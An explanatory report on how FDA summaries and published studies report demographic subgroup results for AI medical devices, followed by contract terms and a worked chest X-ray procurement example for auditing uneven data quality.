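The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the medical devices it authorises. Three teams have counted what the summaries for AI devices contain, and a fourth has reviewed published studies of commercial radiology products.

The review that Bissoto and colleagues cite is *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly the same devices but also counts results for subgroups. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers devices from 2024. The review of published studies is *The current state of demographic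 subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026).

| Review | Material | Gave patients' race or ethnicity | Gave results for any subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692 devices, 1995–2023 | 3.6% | not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices, 1995–2023 | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 devices, 2024 | 15.5% | not counted |
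| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies of 252 products | 8% | 15% |

Bissoto and colleagues say that "age subgroups" are reported for fewer than 19% of devices, but Muralidharan and colleagues, whose figure is 18.4% in the abstract and 19.4% in the results, counted any information about patients' ages. A summary can give the ages of test patients without showing how well the device worked for each age group. Lin and colleagues found results by age for only 37 of the 691 devices, or about 5%, and by race or ethnicity for 17.

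Disclosure may be improving. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 19.3% of devices cleared since 2021, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. But Walston and colleagues found no significant increase over time in the published studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about as likely as others to include subgroup results. Chest X-ray studies included them more often than most, in 24 of 79 cases.

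Even these results would rarely reveal a problem like the chest-drain failure. Lin and colleagues list subgroups defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, body mass index, diabetes and skin tone, not by how the image was taken or what else appears in it.

Walston and colleagues apply the bound from the first section, E/p_g, to sensitivity. If a model's overall sensitivity is S and a subgroup makes up a share x of the cases, the lowest possible sensitivity in the subgroup is

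S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

or zero if the result is negative. Across 27 studies of one chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, sensitivity averaged 84%, and women typically made up 47% of patients. The model could therefore have caught as few as 66% of cases in women. (Strictly, x should be women's share of the patients with the disease.) For a subgroup with 14% of the cases, sensitivity could have been zero. The formula gives only the worst case that the average allows, and the real gap may be small.

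A buyer can't treat FDA clearance as a substitute for these results. About 95% of the 2024 devices got clearance by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, a route that does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of more than 1,300 authorised AI devices had been tested for whether they improve patients' health.

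*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* notes that manufacturers may have given the FDA information that never became public. A buyer should ask for any subgroup results that a supplier has already sent to a regulator, since sharing them takes almost no extra work.

### Contract terms for uneven quality

A buyer should first ask for a table of the data's sources, with the size and error rate of each. The example below uses invented numbers for a model that detects collapsed lungs, and assumes that an independent radiologist checked 200 labels from each source.

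| Source | X-rays | Who or what labelled them | Wrong labels in 200 | Error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | 90,000 | Two radiologists | 2 | 1% (0.3% to 3.6%) |
| Outpatient clinics | 70,000 | Software, from reports | 6 | 3% (1.4% to 6.4%) |
| Intensive care | 30,000 | Software, from reports | 8 | 4% (2.0% to 7.7%) |
| Follow-up scans | 10,000 | Software, from reports | 44 | 22% (16.8% to 28.2%) |

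The error rate weighted by size is 3.2%, so the dataset would meet an overall limit of 5%. If the contract applies the same limit to each source, the follow-up scans clearly fail. They make up only 5% of the records but contain about a third of the wrong labels. Emergency departments pass, and the other two sources need a larger sample because their intervals include 5%.

The table should also show how well two people agree when they label the same records from a slice. The simple percentage can mislead when a condition is rare. If two readers each mark 5% of scans as abnormal at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

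κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the readers agree on 96% of the scans, κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is much less impressive than 96%, and it means that many of the "abnormal" labels are in dispute.

The buyer needs the right to check the supplier's figures by drawing its own stratified samples. The supplier should first provide a list of record numbers with the source, date and labeller of each. The buyer then picks records at random from each slice. The supplier should also give the buyer a digital fingerprint of the dataset before the draw, because a supplier that knew in advance which records would be checked could correct only those. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the data, so an auditor can use it to confirm that the records are unchanged.

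The supplier should have to notify the buyer when the data change, and the threshold for notice should apply to each slice. Adding 5,000 records to a million changes the dataset by only 0.5%, but it could double the size of a slice. The contract could require notice of any new source, labelling method or underlying model, and of any change of more than 10% in a slice. Regulators won't necessarily review each change, because the FDA can authorise specified updates in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Almarie and colleagues found such plans in 16.7% of the 2024 summaries.

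The buyer should test every update. The supplier keeps the old version running while the buyer tries both versions on the same private cases. The new version replaces the old one only if no important slice gets worse by more than an agreed margin, regardless of how the average changes.

Remedies also need to depend on the worst slice. Suppose a hospital pays €100,000 a year, and sensitivity falls by 20 points in a slice with 5% of the cases. Average sensitivity falls by one point, so a refund proportional to that drop would be about €1,000, too little to make a supplier fix anything. A stronger clause lets the hospital stop using the model on that slice at once, sets a deadline for a repair and allows the hospital to end the contract if the repaired model fails its test. The European Commission's clauses offer a basis for this, since a supplier that misses the deadline set in an audit report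 is in default.

Such a clause should also protect the supplier from chance failures. When ten slices are all sound, at least one will still fail a test at the 5% level about 40% of the time. If a penalty applies only when the same slice fails again on fresh cases, the chance of wrongly penalizing the supplier drops to about 2.5%. The contract should also limit false alarms in each slice, because a supplier could otherwise meet any sensitivity target by making the model flag nearly everything.

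### What suppliers may object to

Suppliers can fairly argue that a list of sources would help their competitors. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, has accepted some such concerns. Under its proposed clause for large language models, as revised in June 2026, contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

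A buyer usually doesn't need to see the records. An independent auditor can read them on the supplier's premises under a confidentiality agreement, then report only the size and error rate of each slice, with code names for the sources. This works only if the auditor chooses which records to read.

Privacy is a stronger objection for medical data, because the supplier may have no legal right to share patients' scans. Inspection on the premises also helps here, particularly if the supplier first removes names and dates of birth. Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* describes a permission to process personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. But the Article 10 provision that this permission replaced barred developers from passing the most sensitive data to anyone else, so a buyer shouldn't assume it can have copies.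 Very small slices can also identify people, so the auditor can merge them with similar slices in the report while still checking them separately.

The cost of an audit depends mostly on expert time. If two radiologists each read the 800 X-rays in the example and spend two minutes on each, the work takes about 53 hours. Under the European Commission's clauses, the buyer pays the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, a reasonable fee for the supplier's own costs. Hospitals that buy the same product could share one audit. Smaller suppliers may have less paperwork ready, since the AI Act will let them use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

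Some suppliers can't report error rates because nobody labelled the data, or because they built their product on another company's model. A supplier with unlabelled records can sort them by source and date and have experts label a sample from each group. If another company holds the records, the contract can require the supplier to obtain the same promises from that company. The General Services Administration's proposal has a separate clause for each of four roles: developing a language model, hosting it, adapting it and delivering the finished service. If no company in the chain will report an error rate for a kind of case, the supplier should write "unknown" in the table, and the buyer should plan to test more cases of that kind.

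### A hospital buys a chest X-ray model

Suppose a public hospital in the EU is considering the model from the table, again with invented results. The supplier advertises that the model catches 90% of collapsed lungs. In the hospital's archive, a fifth of patients with a collapsed lung had no chest drain, and the hospital most wants the model to find these untreated patients. With S = 0.90 and x = 0.20, the model's sensitivity in this group could be as low as 50% even if the advertised figure is correct.

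The hospital starts by listing its slices: scans with and without a drain, small collapses, first and follow-up scans, pacemakers, each scanner, age and sex. It also lists the direction of the X-ray beam because, in the data Bissoto and colleagues studied, the model detected 59% of enlarged hearts when the beam passed from back to front and 46% when it passed from front to back.

It then asks the supplier for the table of sources, the results and number of cases for each slice, and any subgroup results already given to a regulator. The supplier has results by age and sex but none for patients with and without chest drains, because nobody marked the drains.

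Whatever the supplier agrees to show, the hospital runs an acceptance test. Its radiologists relabel archived scans of 400 collapsed lungs with a drain and 400 without one, along with normal scans to measure false alarms. The hospital sets a pass mark of 80% sensitivity for every slice. The model catches 376 of the cases with a drain (94%) and 300 of those without (75%, with a 95% interval of 70.5% to 79.0%). In the hospital's usual mix of patients, that averages about 90%, as the supplier advertised, but the model fails on the cases without a drain, which matter most. How much the hospital can learn about why depends on its access to the data.

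With full access, an auditor visits the supplier, reads 200 records from each source, and finds the 22% error rate in follow-up scans. Many of the errors are small collapses that doctors were monitoring without a drain. The radiologists had written "no change" in their reports, which the software recorded as no collapse. The supplier corrects the labels on all 10,000 follow-up scans and retrains the model several times, with everything else unchanged. The new models detect an average of 84% of the cases without a drain and still detect 94% of those with one.

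The gap has shrunk from 19 points to 10, so the wrong labels caused about half of it. The rest could come from the model's reliance on drains or from the difficulty of seeing small collapses. Retraining with the drains covered up would help separate these explanations. The hospital tests the version that the supplier plans to deliver, which catches 336 of the 400 cases. The interval runs from 80.1% to 87.3%, so this version just passes.

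Some faults stay hidden even with full access. If 40 of the 90,000 emergency scans share an unusual fault that nobody recorded, a random sample of 200 has only about an 8.5% chance of including even one. Good records don't remove this problem. Bissoto and colleagues had more than 80 recorded facts to draw on, but could not identify why sensitivity was 39% (±18 points) and 15% in two of their groups of scans with support devices. Relabelling also wouldn't correct a mistake that all the radiologists make.

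Partial access could mean a random sample of 400 records. The auditor would expect about 13 wrong labels, or 3.2%, and if the records didn't show their source, the dataset would look fine. With the sources marked, about 20 of the records would be follow-up scans, and about four of those would have wrong labels. With so few scans, the confidence interval for the error rate runs from 8% to 42%. This estimate is too imprecise to measure the problem, but it justifies asking for 200 more follow-up scans. If the supplier refuses, the hospital can't confirm its strong suspicion about the labels by retraining. It would also have to trust the supplier that the sample was random and that the sources were marked correctly.

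With no access, the hospital knows that the model misses too many collapses when there is no drain, but not why. Rare slices are also hard to test. If the archive has only 15 collapsed lungs in children, a model that misses 18% of such cases in the long run would still catch all 15 by luck about 5% of the time. The hospital might also never test a slice it hasn't thought of, such as scans from a machine it will install next year.

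After the full audit, the hospital signs for the corrected version under a contract that requires the 80% pass mark for every slice, notice of data changes and a new test after each update. With partial or no access, it rejects the version that failed and asks for a new one, which has to pass the same private test. If it passes, the hospital signs for one year instead of five and uses the model only to move flagged scans up the reading queue. Radiologists still read every scan, so a scan with a collapse that the model misses waits about as long as it would have without the model.
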